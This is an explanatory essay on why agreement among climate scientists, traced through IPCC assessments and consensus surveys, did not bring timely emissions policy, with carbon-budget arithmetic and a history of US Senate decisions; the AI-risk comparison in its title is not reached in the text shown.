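# Why scientific consensus on climate change did not bring timely policy, and what this suggests for AI risk

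## What would timely action on climate change have been?

Climate change usually means the warming of the Earth since the nineteenth century caused by gases that people release into the air. Sunlight heats the land and sea, which give off the heat as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases, such as carbon dioxide and methane, absorb some of that radiation and send part of it back down, so the surface warms until the planet loses as much energy as it receives. Carbon dioxide, most of it from burning coal, oil and gas, accounts for the largest share of the warming. Temperatures have risen about 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in October 2026.

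Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Land and oceans took up 49% of what people emitted over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget*, a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The rest stayed in the air, and much of it will remain there for centuries, whereas most methane breaks down within a couple of decades. Peak warming therefore depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, and hardly at all on when they emit it. The remaining carbon budget is the total that humanity can still emit without exceeding a given limit on warming. Ten years of delay use up ten years of emissions from that budget, so staying within the same limit then requires steeper cuts. In the meantime, companies have built another decade's worth of power stations, furnaces and car engines that someone must scrap early or pay to replace.

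Governments set up separate institutions for assessing climate science and negotiating policy. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research for governments. The IPCC does no research of its own, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. It published its first assessment in 1990. In 1992 governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to keeping greenhouse gases below a level that would interfere dangerously with the climate. The convention did not specify that level or set binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries but not for developing countries, including China and India. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each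 government writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's shared aim, as set out in Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025*, is to hold warming well below 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

### Cause, harm and response

People who say that scientists agree about climate change may have any of three questions in mind, and it matters which.

Evidence can settle whether humans are warming the planet. This is a question of cause, and climate scientists answer it through attribution, which means showing that a particular cause produced an observed change. The phrase "scientific consensus on climate change" usually refers to agreement on this question among nearly all researchers with relevant expertise.

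The question of harm is how much damage a given amount of warming will do, to whom and how soon. Much of this is also a scientific question, but the answer depends partly on how well societies adapt and on how people weigh a ruined harvest in 2090 against a higher electricity bill today. Researchers who agree entirely about what causes warming can therefore disagree widely about how much harm it will do.

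Measurement also can't determine how much risk is tolerable, or how fast countries should cut emissions (climate researchers call this mitigation), by what means, and at whose expense.

People who agree on one of these may still disagree on the next. A minister in a poor country can accept all of the IPCC's findings on the causes of climate change, expect terrible harm, and still hold that the countries that grew rich on coal should cut emissions first. A coal miner in a rich country can accept the same science and vote against closing the mine.

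This also means that scientists cannot say, purely as scientists, what would have counted as timely action, because that depends on what the action was meant to prevent. Researchers could tell delegates roughly what 1.5°C and 2°C of warming would mean for reefs, harvests and coastlines, but the delegates chose those figures through negotiation.

### The price of waiting

The goal that is hardest to dispute is the one governments chose themselves, keeping warming well below 2°C. By this standard, action would have been timely if it had begun early enough to meet that goal with yearly emissions cuts small enough to avoid an economic crisis.

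According to CSIRO, global fossil emissions fell by 1.5% around the financial crisis of 2009, by 3.3% as the Soviet Union dissolved and by 5.7% in the pandemic year of 2020. Each time they rose again, generally to new highs. A planned cut need not hurt as much as a recession that lowers emissions by the same amount, since a wind farm can replace a coal plant without anyone losing power. Still, cutting emissions every year by as much as they fell in 2020 would be unprecedented.

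Annual carbon dioxide emissions from burning fossil fuels and making cement rose 70% instead of falling, from about 22.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to 38.6 billion in 2024, according to the yearly series in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). About 58% of the fossil carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850 dates from 1990 or later. Emissions stayed near the 2024 level in 2025. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives 38.4 billion tonnes for that year, based on a newer edition of the same accounts with slightly different methods.

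Because of the delay, emissions must now fall faster to meet any given temperature limit. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year indefinitely, the total emitted from then on equals the first year's emissions divided by that percentage. The required annual cut is therefore this year's emissions divided by the remaining budget. CSIRO puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C at 1,035 billion tonnes. Total emissions, including those from deforestation, are 43.3 billion tonnes a year, so they would have to fall by 4.2% a year.

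For an earlier start, we add back what people have emitted since then, which is roughly 710 billion tonnes since the beginning of 2010 and another 650 billion over the two decades before. Annual emissions were also lower then. The table shows the division for three starting dates and three limits.

| Cuts begin in | To stay below 2°C | To stay below 1.7°C | To stay below 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
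| 1990 | 1.2% a year | 1.5% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 2010 | 2.3% a year | 3.3% a year | 4.6% a year |
| 2027 | 4.2% a year | 8.5% a year | 29% a year |

These figures are rough. They assume even odds of staying within each temperature limit, no technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and worldwide cuts that begin at full speed on 1 January, which no policy could achieve. The carbon budgets also change slightly with each new estimate. None of this changes the overall pattern. A path to 2°C starting in 1990 would have halved emissions about every 57 years, while one starting in 2027 has to halve them every 16. "Well below 2°C" lies between the first two columns, and the world could have met it by cutting emissions every year from 1990 by about as much as they fell in 2009.

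It would be unfair to blame the leaders of 1990 (top row) for missing a 2°C limit, because no government had adopted one and the IPCC was then far more tentative about the cause of warming than it later became. The delay after 2010 is harder to excuse. By then the IPCC had published four full assessments, the climate convention was eighteen years old, and staying within 2°C still required cutting emissions by only 2.3% a year. Waiting another seventeen years nearly doubled the annual cut needed for 2°C and put 1.5°C out of reach, since nobody proposes to cut global emissions by 29% a year.

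### Where emissions stand in 2026

UNEP reaches much the same conclusion by a different method. Its annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares where emissions are heading with where they would have to go. The 2026 edition, published on 21 October, covers all greenhouse gases. It converts methane and the others into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so its totals are larger than those for carbon dioxide alone.

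The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes on this measure in 2025, about 0.1 billion less than the year before, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported. The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, so this drop doesn't show whether emissions have peaked. If governments keep their current policies, UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 and more after that. If they carry out their pledges in full and make similar efforts afterwards, the figure is 2.6°C. If they also keep every net-zero promise, it is about 2.1°C, which is still not "well below 2°C".

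UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer keep warming below about 1.6°C. In the best scenario it could construct, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. For that, countries would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Their pledges amount to cuts of 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

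A 45% cut in ten years averages 5.7% a year, compared with about 5% in the earlier pathways from the IPCC's most recent full assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026). Fossil emissions also fell 5.7% in 2020, when governments shut much of the world economy. The average understates the cuts needed in later years. UNEP's milestones imply cuts of about 4% a year to 2030, nearly 8% a year from 2030 to 2035, and almost 11% a year from 2035 to 2040.

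Even this would not be enough without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide. The scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes from the atmosphere over the century, about eight years' worth of current emissions, and storing it permanently. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, from the Global Carbon Budget, the annual accounts of an international research group, reports that removal now offsets less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year, excluding conventional means such as planting trees. It is hard to rely heavily on an industry that would have to grow so much, and UNEP itself is unsure whether it can.

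Every five more years at the present rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. "We procrastinated," Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, told the *Guardian*, as quoted in *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026).

### What did work

This account is arguably too gloomy. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century, while current policies point to 2.8°C, according to 2025 UNEP findings covered in *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP gives the agreement a key role in that fall, as reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Half a degree less warming would avoid a great deal of damage, if the lower projection holds.

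Renewable energy has grown faster than almost anyone planned for. Since 2015 renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as in UNEP's scenarios of that year, and solar capacity seven times as fast, the Mail & Guardian reported. Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3% a year in the decade to 2025. Countries can also cut emissions without a slump. By CSIRO's count, 40 economies made significant cuts while growing in the decade to 2025, up from 22 in the decade before, and those 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions.

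Policy has helped limit emissions. UNEP's researchers reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that policies for the electricity sector lowered emissions by 9% on average. Carbon taxes and emissions trading were associated with reductions of 5% to 13%, varying widely by design and place. These reductions are relative to what emissions would have been without the policies, so emissions can still rise under a successful policy where demand is growing quickly. The review shows that governments had effective policies available, but not that they used them aggressively enough.

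Projections of future warming have also stopped falling. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. A year later UNEP raised that projection to 2.6°C, partly because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers had revised past emissions upwards. Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions and 124 increased them.

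Fossil emissions may fall by 0.4% in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), though the estimate ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Most of the expected fall comes from the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil supplies. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. This is a remarkable achievement for technologies that were barely used in 1990, but they would have to offset the remaining third as well just to stop emissions from growing.

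Climate policy can therefore fairly be said to have failed on timing. Governments accepted a duty to act in 1992 and a temperature limit in 2015. For most of the years in between, cuts of one to three per cent a year would have been enough to meet that limit, but governments let emissions rise. Warming can no longer be kept to 1.5°C, only brought back down to it later. Keeping it to 2°C is still possible on paper, but would take about three and a half times the annual effort required had cuts begun in 1990. The policies themselves mostly did what their designers intended wherever governments kept them in place.

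## When did climate scientists agree, and on what?

How much blame governments deserve for the delay depends on what scientists could tell them at the time. In 1979, a group of American scientists predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. It was 2021 before the IPCC stated, without any qualifier, that humans had already warmed it. People date scientific agreement to both years, and to several in between, mostly because they mean different claims. Scientists could be confident that carbon dioxide would warm the planet well before measurements showed that it had.

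### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The IPCC assesses existing research, and hundreds of volunteers have to agree on its findings. Its three working groups cover physical science, the impacts of warming, and mitigation. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's bureau chooses among them. For the Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, the bureaus chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations (IPCC, 2024). They try to balance regions, disciplines and scientific views, and may choose experts from industry and non-profit organisations.

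IPCC authors send their first draft to any interested expert who registers, revise it, and send the second draft to experts and governments together. Governments then comment in writing once more on the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the final report, so critics can check how the authors answered objections.

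The IPCC also gives fixed meanings to words such as "likely". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the scale that IPCC authors still used in 2021. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. They normally give a probability only when confidence is high. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

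Finally, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists until everyone agrees on it. The IPCC (2024) calls this approval. The full report gets only "acceptance", which means that governments endorse it as an objective and balanced account without negotiating its wording. Any change to the summary must be consistent with the full report, and the authors are in the room to enforce that. The talks often continue through the final nights, as Katharine Mach, a climate scientist who has studied them, told Inside Climate News in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

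Governments also have other ways to influence the text. *The politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, traces their efforts back to the report's outline and the nomination of authors. In 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the Sixth Assessment's final volume. Major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relied on the only media outlet allowed to observe. The consistency rule stops delegates from inserting false statements, but it gives authors less help when delegates want to leave out true ones.

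### From prediction to attribution

The usual starting point is the 1979 Charney report, published by the National Research Council and named after the meteorologist Jule Charney. At the time, researchers had measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii for only two decades, temperature records showed no definitive trend, and climate models were primitive, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*. Charney's group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. It relied mainly on the physics of the greenhouse effect, which water vapour amplifies because warmer air holds more of it. The foreword warned that because the oceans slow down any visible change, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

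In 1985 scientists met at Villach in Austria and concluded that climate change was closer than they had thought. They found that the combined effect of all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide, could equal a doubling of carbon dioxide before the middle of the 21st century, according to the International Science Council. They expected the first half of that century to bring greater warming than any in human history, according to *Villach Konferenz Ereignis*, a record from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt.

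The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, was firm about future warming but much less so about the cause of past warming. Its *Policymakers Summary* called it "certain" that human emissions would warm the Earth's surface. The IPCC calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%, and warned that delay would mean deeper cuts. But the planet had warmed by only 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, about as much as the climate varies naturally. The warming could be largely natural, or natural cooling could be hiding an even larger human effect. The IPCC did not expect an unequivocal answer for a decade or more.

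To work out what is causing the warming, researchers look for patterns they call fingerprints. They run climate models with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, then again with greenhouse gases and air pollution added. They compare the amount and pattern of warming in each set of runs with instrument records. For example, a brighter sun would warm the upper atmosphere as well as the surface, while extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it. Balloons and satellites have recorded cooling in the stratosphere, although ozone loss also contributed to it.

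According to the IPCC (2007), researchers had found by 2001 that natural influences might explain some of the warming in the first half of the twentieth century but could not account for the warming in the second half. Even if the models underestimated natural variability by half, the human influence would probably still be detectable. For the next assessment, researchers had 58 runs of 14 models that included human influences and 19 runs of five models that did not. Only the models with human influences reproduced the observed pattern (IPCC, 2007).

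Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report, set the findings of all six assessments side by side. In shortened form they are:

| Assessment | Finding on the cause of warming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | It could be largely natural | None given |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | At least 66% |
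| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since mid-century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Humans extremely likely caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | At least 95% |
| 2021 | Humans have unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The claim changed over time, so the sequence is a little less neat than it looks. In 1995 the IPCC found only some human influence, and its *Summary for Policymakers* included a section headed "There are still many uncertainties". From 2001 to 2013 the finding was about whether humans had caused most of the warming. In 2021 the word "unequivocal" again applied to whether humans had warmed the planet at all. The 2021 report estimated human-caused warming at 1.07°C (likely range 0.8 to 1.3°C), almost the same as measured warming.

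The IPCC had also used "unequivocal" in 2007, but only to describe the warming itself, not its human cause, as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out.

### Counting the agreement

The IPCC's wording shows how strong its authors thought the evidence was, but not how many scientists agreed with them. From 2004 onwards, other researchers tried to find out.

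One way to measure agreement among climate scientists is to count papers. The historian Naomi Oreskes (2004), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, read 928 abstracts from journal articles published between 1993 and 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". In three quarters of them, the authors stated or implied that humans were changing the climate, and in none did they disagree. The remaining quarter covered methods or ancient climates and took no position.

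The famous figure of 97% comes from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011, with these results:

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
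| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | Left out |

The 97% figure is 3,896 divided by 4,014, the number of abstracts left after excluding the two thirds that took no position. Critics have made much of this exclusion, but it is reasonable because a biologist writing about corals in warmer water has no more need to restate the cause of warming than a seismologist has to restate plate tectonics. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own full papers and received ratings for 2,142. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Only about one in seven authors replied, so this check is useful but far from perfect.

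A bigger weakness is that raters needed little evidence to count an abstract as an endorsement. Only 64 abstracts explicitly attributed most of the warming to humans, while nine explicitly put the human share below half. In 2,910 others, the raters inferred agreement, for instance from a proposed way of cutting emissions. The study is therefore very good evidence that hardly anyone publishing in the field rejected human-caused warming, but much weaker evidence that 97% of papers attributed most of it to humans.

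The economist Richard Tol criticised the study on other grounds in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Literature* (2014), arguing that the search terms had produced an unrepresentative sample and that tired raters had judged inconsistently. The two raters of each abstract had initially disagreed in about a third of cases. Tol corrected statistically for such errors and put the consensus at 91%. Cook's team replied that his correction implied about 300 more papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found.

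Tol returned to the argument in 2016 with a list of surveys that gave lower figures. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), including researchers who had led several of the other counts, replied in *Consensus on Consensus*. It found agreement of 90% to 100% among publishing climate scientists, depending on the question and the sample. Tol's low figures came largely from groups with less expertise, such as economic geologists, or from counting the lack of a stated position as dissent. Cook's side had the stronger case, although the complaints about the raters were reasonable. Tol did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause, so the dispute was over how large the majority was.

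Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Of 3,146 respondents, 82% said yes. Among climate specialists who published mostly on climate change, 97% said yes, but that was only 75 of 77 people. The question was also easy to agree with, since someone who thought humans had caused a third of the warming could say yes.

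Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, avoided a small sample by classifying 1,372 researchers according to the public statements they had signed and whether they had contributed to the IPCC. By this measure, 97% to 98% of the most active researchers were convinced that humans had caused most of the recent warming. But the team never asked the researchers for their views, and counting IPCC contributors as convinced assumes part of the result.

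Later studies found even fewer dissenters. *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 papers its search had found, all published from 2012 onwards, and identified four as sceptical. Its headline figure counts papers with no position as part of the consensus, which is too generous. Leaving those out, as Cook did, still gives 845 endorsements out of 849, or 99.5%.

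*Consensus Revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) is probably the best of the surveys. It repeated the 2009 study with a harder question, whether the Earth was warming *mostly* because of human activity. Of 2,780 Earth scientists, 91% agreed. So did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts, including all 105 who had published at least 20 climate papers in five years. Scientists who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't, but that seems unlikely to hide a large group of dissenting experts.

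### What stayed open

All these counts measure agreement on the cause of warming, so a campaigner who cites the 97% in support of a carbon tax is wrongly treating it as agreement on policy.

Estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, stayed close to Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for decades. In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C, named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty and said that it could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. It returned the lower end to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Even within that range, the upper end means 60% more warming than the lower end for the same carbon dioxide concentration.

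Estimates of economic damage vary much more. *Revisiting the Social Cost of Carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) estimated that 3°C of warming would cost about 2% of world income. *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) found that unchecked warming would leave average incomes 23% lower by 2100 than they would be without it. The second paper assumed more warming, but this explains only part of the gap. Economists' main disagreement is over whether heat slows growth year after year or causes a loss from which economies recover.

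Economists must also choose a discount rate, the annual percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. Suppose warming will do $1 million of damage in 100 years. At 1.4% a year, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, preventing that damage is worth about $249,000 today. At 4%, close to the average Nordhaus used at the time, it is worth about $20,000. Two economists can therefore agree on how much warming will occur and how much damage it will do, yet differ twelvefold on how much to spend to prevent it. Their disagreement is partly about interest rates and future growth, and partly about what people owe to those not yet born.

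This gave opponents of any particular policy plenty of respectable expert disagreement to quote, even after experts agreed on the cause of climate change. None of that disagreement was an argument for doing nothing, and Nordhaus has long supported a carbon tax.

### Did consensus make scientists too cautious?

Some researchers think the IPCC's procedure was itself harmful because it made the danger look smaller than it was. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and fear being accused of alarmism more than they fear saying too little. When such scientists must also agree with one another, their conclusions tend to understate the danger.

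The IPCC's sea level projections support the charge that it understated risk. Its projections for 2100 ran up to 95 cm in 1995 and 88 cm in 2001. In 2007 the top of the range fell to 59 cm because the report left out future rapid changes in ice flow. The IPCC's scientists could not agree on how fast the ice sheets might slide into the sea. The report disclosed the omission, but a planner who used only the 59 cm figure would have built a sea wall too low. By 2021 the likely range reached 1.01 m, and that year's report added that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

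The IPCC's temperature projections have not been too low. In 1990 it predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate since then has been a little over 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than that scenario assumed. Chen and colleagues judged past temperature projections broadly consistent with what followed. The IPCC has also exaggerated, as when its 2007 volume on impacts claimed without basis that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. That error embarrassed the whole organisation and helped prompt an outside review of its procedures in 2010.

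Understatement seems to be worst where experts understand a process poorly and the possible harm is large. This matters for policy because people insure against bad outcomes, not average ones. The IPCC knew of the problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned its authors that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, suggested that each author write down an estimate before discussion, and urged them to report unlikely outcomes with severe effects. By 2021 the IPCC was giving such outcomes much more prominence.

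Readers also tend to underestimate how confident the IPCC is. Chen and colleagues cite a study with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, in which lay people took high-probability terms such as "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended. This happened even when the researchers showed them the official definitions.

The case for having governments approve IPCC summaries is mainly political. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) says the IPCC exists to create a consensus that is both scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate. In UN climate talks, delegates usually don't dispute a summary that their own governments have approved. In 2007, Saudi Arabia and the United States both approved the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the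 mid-20th century. A bolder report by scientists alone would have been easier to dismiss, and another error like the one about Himalayan glaciers would have damaged it more.

The procedure probably weakened the warnings about the worst cases somewhat, but it also got hostile governments to accept a set of basic facts in writing. It probably explains little of the delay, because the predictions were alarming enough in 1990, when the IPCC expected about 3°C of further warming before the end of the 21st century if governments did little.

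### Which failures came before the agreement?

Experts broadly agreed by 1990 that emissions would warm the planet. The *Final Statement of the Second World Climate Conference*, from November of that year, refers to a "clear scientific consensus" on the range of warming to expect in the 21st century. Scientists agreed later that humans had caused most of the warming so far. In surveys by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, about two in five climate scientists held this view in 1996, a little over half in 2003 and more than four in five in 2008. The samples included people with little expertise, so these figures may understate agreement among experts, but the trend matches the IPCC's change in wording from "discernible" to "very likely".

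Paper counts give an earlier date. Oreskes found no dissent from 1993 onwards, and Cook's team found high agreement even in the early 1990s. The date is probably earlier because scientists who had doubts about attribution in 1996 seldom wrote papers rejecting it.

The earliest policy failures therefore came before scientists strongly agreed that humans were causing the warming. When governments left binding limits out of the 1992 climate convention, the IPCC still held that the warming so far might be natural. In 1997, when the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, the IPCC had reported only a "discernible" human influence on climate. Politicians who chose delay in those years were ignoring a forecast, which is common, although the convention itself stated that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone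 action.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, two months after governments, including that of the United States, approved the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding that most of the warming observed over the previous 50 years was "likely" due to rising greenhouse gas concentrations.

Lack of scientific agreement does not explain the later policy failures. The US Senate abandoned its main climate bill in 2010, three years after the IPCC judged it "very likely", meaning at least 90% probable, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, the year after the IPCC raised its confidence to "extremely likely". The United States announced its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2025, four years after the IPCC called human influence on warming "unequivocal". More than half of the carbon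 dioxide that people have emitted since 1990 dates from 2010 or later, after the first of these findings.

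## What did democracies do while the agreement grew?

The United States is the most important case. It has released more than 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas since 1850, nearly a quarter of the world total, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The table lists the main US decisions alongside the IPCC's latest conclusion at the time about the cause of warming.

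| Year | US decision | Latest IPCC finding on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Senate ratifies the UN climate convention unanimously | Could be largely natural |
| 1993 | Energy tax dies in the Senate | Could be largely natural |
| 1997 | Senate opposes a Kyoto-style treaty, 95–0 | "Discernible" human influence |
| 2001 | President Bush rejects the Kyoto Protocol | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of it |
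| 2003 | Senate rejects a cap on emissions, 43–55 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of it |
| 2009–10 | House passes a cap, 219–212, and the Senate never votes | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of it |
| 2022 | Supreme Court narrows federal power over power plants, 6–3 | Humans unequivocally warmed the planet |
| 2022 | Senate passes the Inflation Reduction Act, 51–50 | Humans unequivocally warmed the planet |
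| 2025 | Senate votes to undo much of that act, 51–50 | Humans unequivocally warmed the planet |
| 2026 | Government repeals the endangerment finding and leaves the Paris Agreement | Humans unequivocally warmed the planet |

The IPCC's certainty about the cause of warming (right-hand column) grew steadily, but political action (middle column) did not. The Senate's only unanimous vote in favour of action came when the IPCC was least sure of the cause.

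### A treaty without limits

In June 1988 James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not natural variation. Many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon, and the IPCC made a much weaker claim two years later. The subject still appealed to politicians, and that summer George H. W. Bush, then running for president as a Republican, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

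As president, Bush sent negotiators who insisted on keeping binding limits out of the 1992 convention. The Senate could then ratify it unanimously, since it required almost nothing of the United States.

In February 1993, President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels, measured in British thermal units, mainly to reduce the budget deficit but also to cut pollution and oil imports. The House passed a budget containing the tax by 219 votes to 213. In the Senate, the bill had to pass the Finance Committee, where Democrats held 11 of 20 seats. One of those Democrats, David Boren of Oklahoma, an oil state, refused to support it. The Senate replaced the tax with an extra tax of 4.3 cents a gallon on motor fuel. Republicans won the House the next year, and Democrats who had voted for the tax before the Senate dropped it concluded that they should not take such a vote again.

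In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any climate treaty that lacked commitments from developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of senators, so 34 can block one. Senators who wanted action on climate, such as John Kerry, also voted for it, as advice to the negotiators. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, would have required the United States to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

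When President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, he gave three reasons in a letter to senators: the protocol exempted most of the world, it would hurt the economy, and scientific knowledge of the causes of climate change was incomplete. He then asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work. Its committee broadly agreed with the IPCC in its June report, but Bush kept his position. The third reason therefore seems unlikely to have influenced his decision much.

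### Sixty votes

In 2003, Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, tried to pass a cap-and-trade law. In a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, which companies can buy and sell. The firms that can cut emissions most cheaply then make most of the cuts. The bill had a mild target of returning emissions to their 2000 level by 2010. Six Republicans voted for it, and ten Democrats voted against it.

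That bill fell short of even a simple majority, but a simple majority is usually not enough. Senate rules require 60 of the 100 votes to end debate on a bill, so opponents can block it by refusing to let the debate end, which is called a filibuster. In 2008, senators voted 48 to 36 to end debate on a more ambitious cap-and-trade bill, with many absent, but the bill failed because it needed 60 votes. Every state has two senators, so in theory 41 senators from the least populous states can stop a law while representing about 11% of Americans. Real coalitions are never that lopsided, but coal, oil and farm states have far more weight in the Senate than their populations would give them.

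The bill that came closest to becoming law, named after its Democratic sponsors Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It passed the House with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against. Democrats then held 60 Senate seats for a few months, just enough to overcome a filibuster, so without Republican votes they needed every one of their own senators, including those from states that mine coal or build cars. Industries lobbied hard on both sides. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote. It clearly lacked 60 votes and may well have lacked 50.

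Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a stage at which a minority or a single institution can stop a measure. A US climate law has to get through committees in both chambers, pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate, get the president's signature and usually survive a court challenge. Opponents can block it at any of these stages. Veto points therefore protect existing policy, which is a reasonable safeguard against hasty laws on many subjects but works badly for a problem that gets worse without action.

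Certain budget bills can bypass the filibuster and pass with a simple majority, but they may contain little except taxes and spending. This largely explains why the largest climate law in US history, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, limits almost no one's emissions. It offered tax credits and grants, initially estimated at about $370 billion, for wind and solar power, electric cars, batteries and factories. Every Republican in Congress opposed it, and it passed the Senate on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, had decided how much he would accept.

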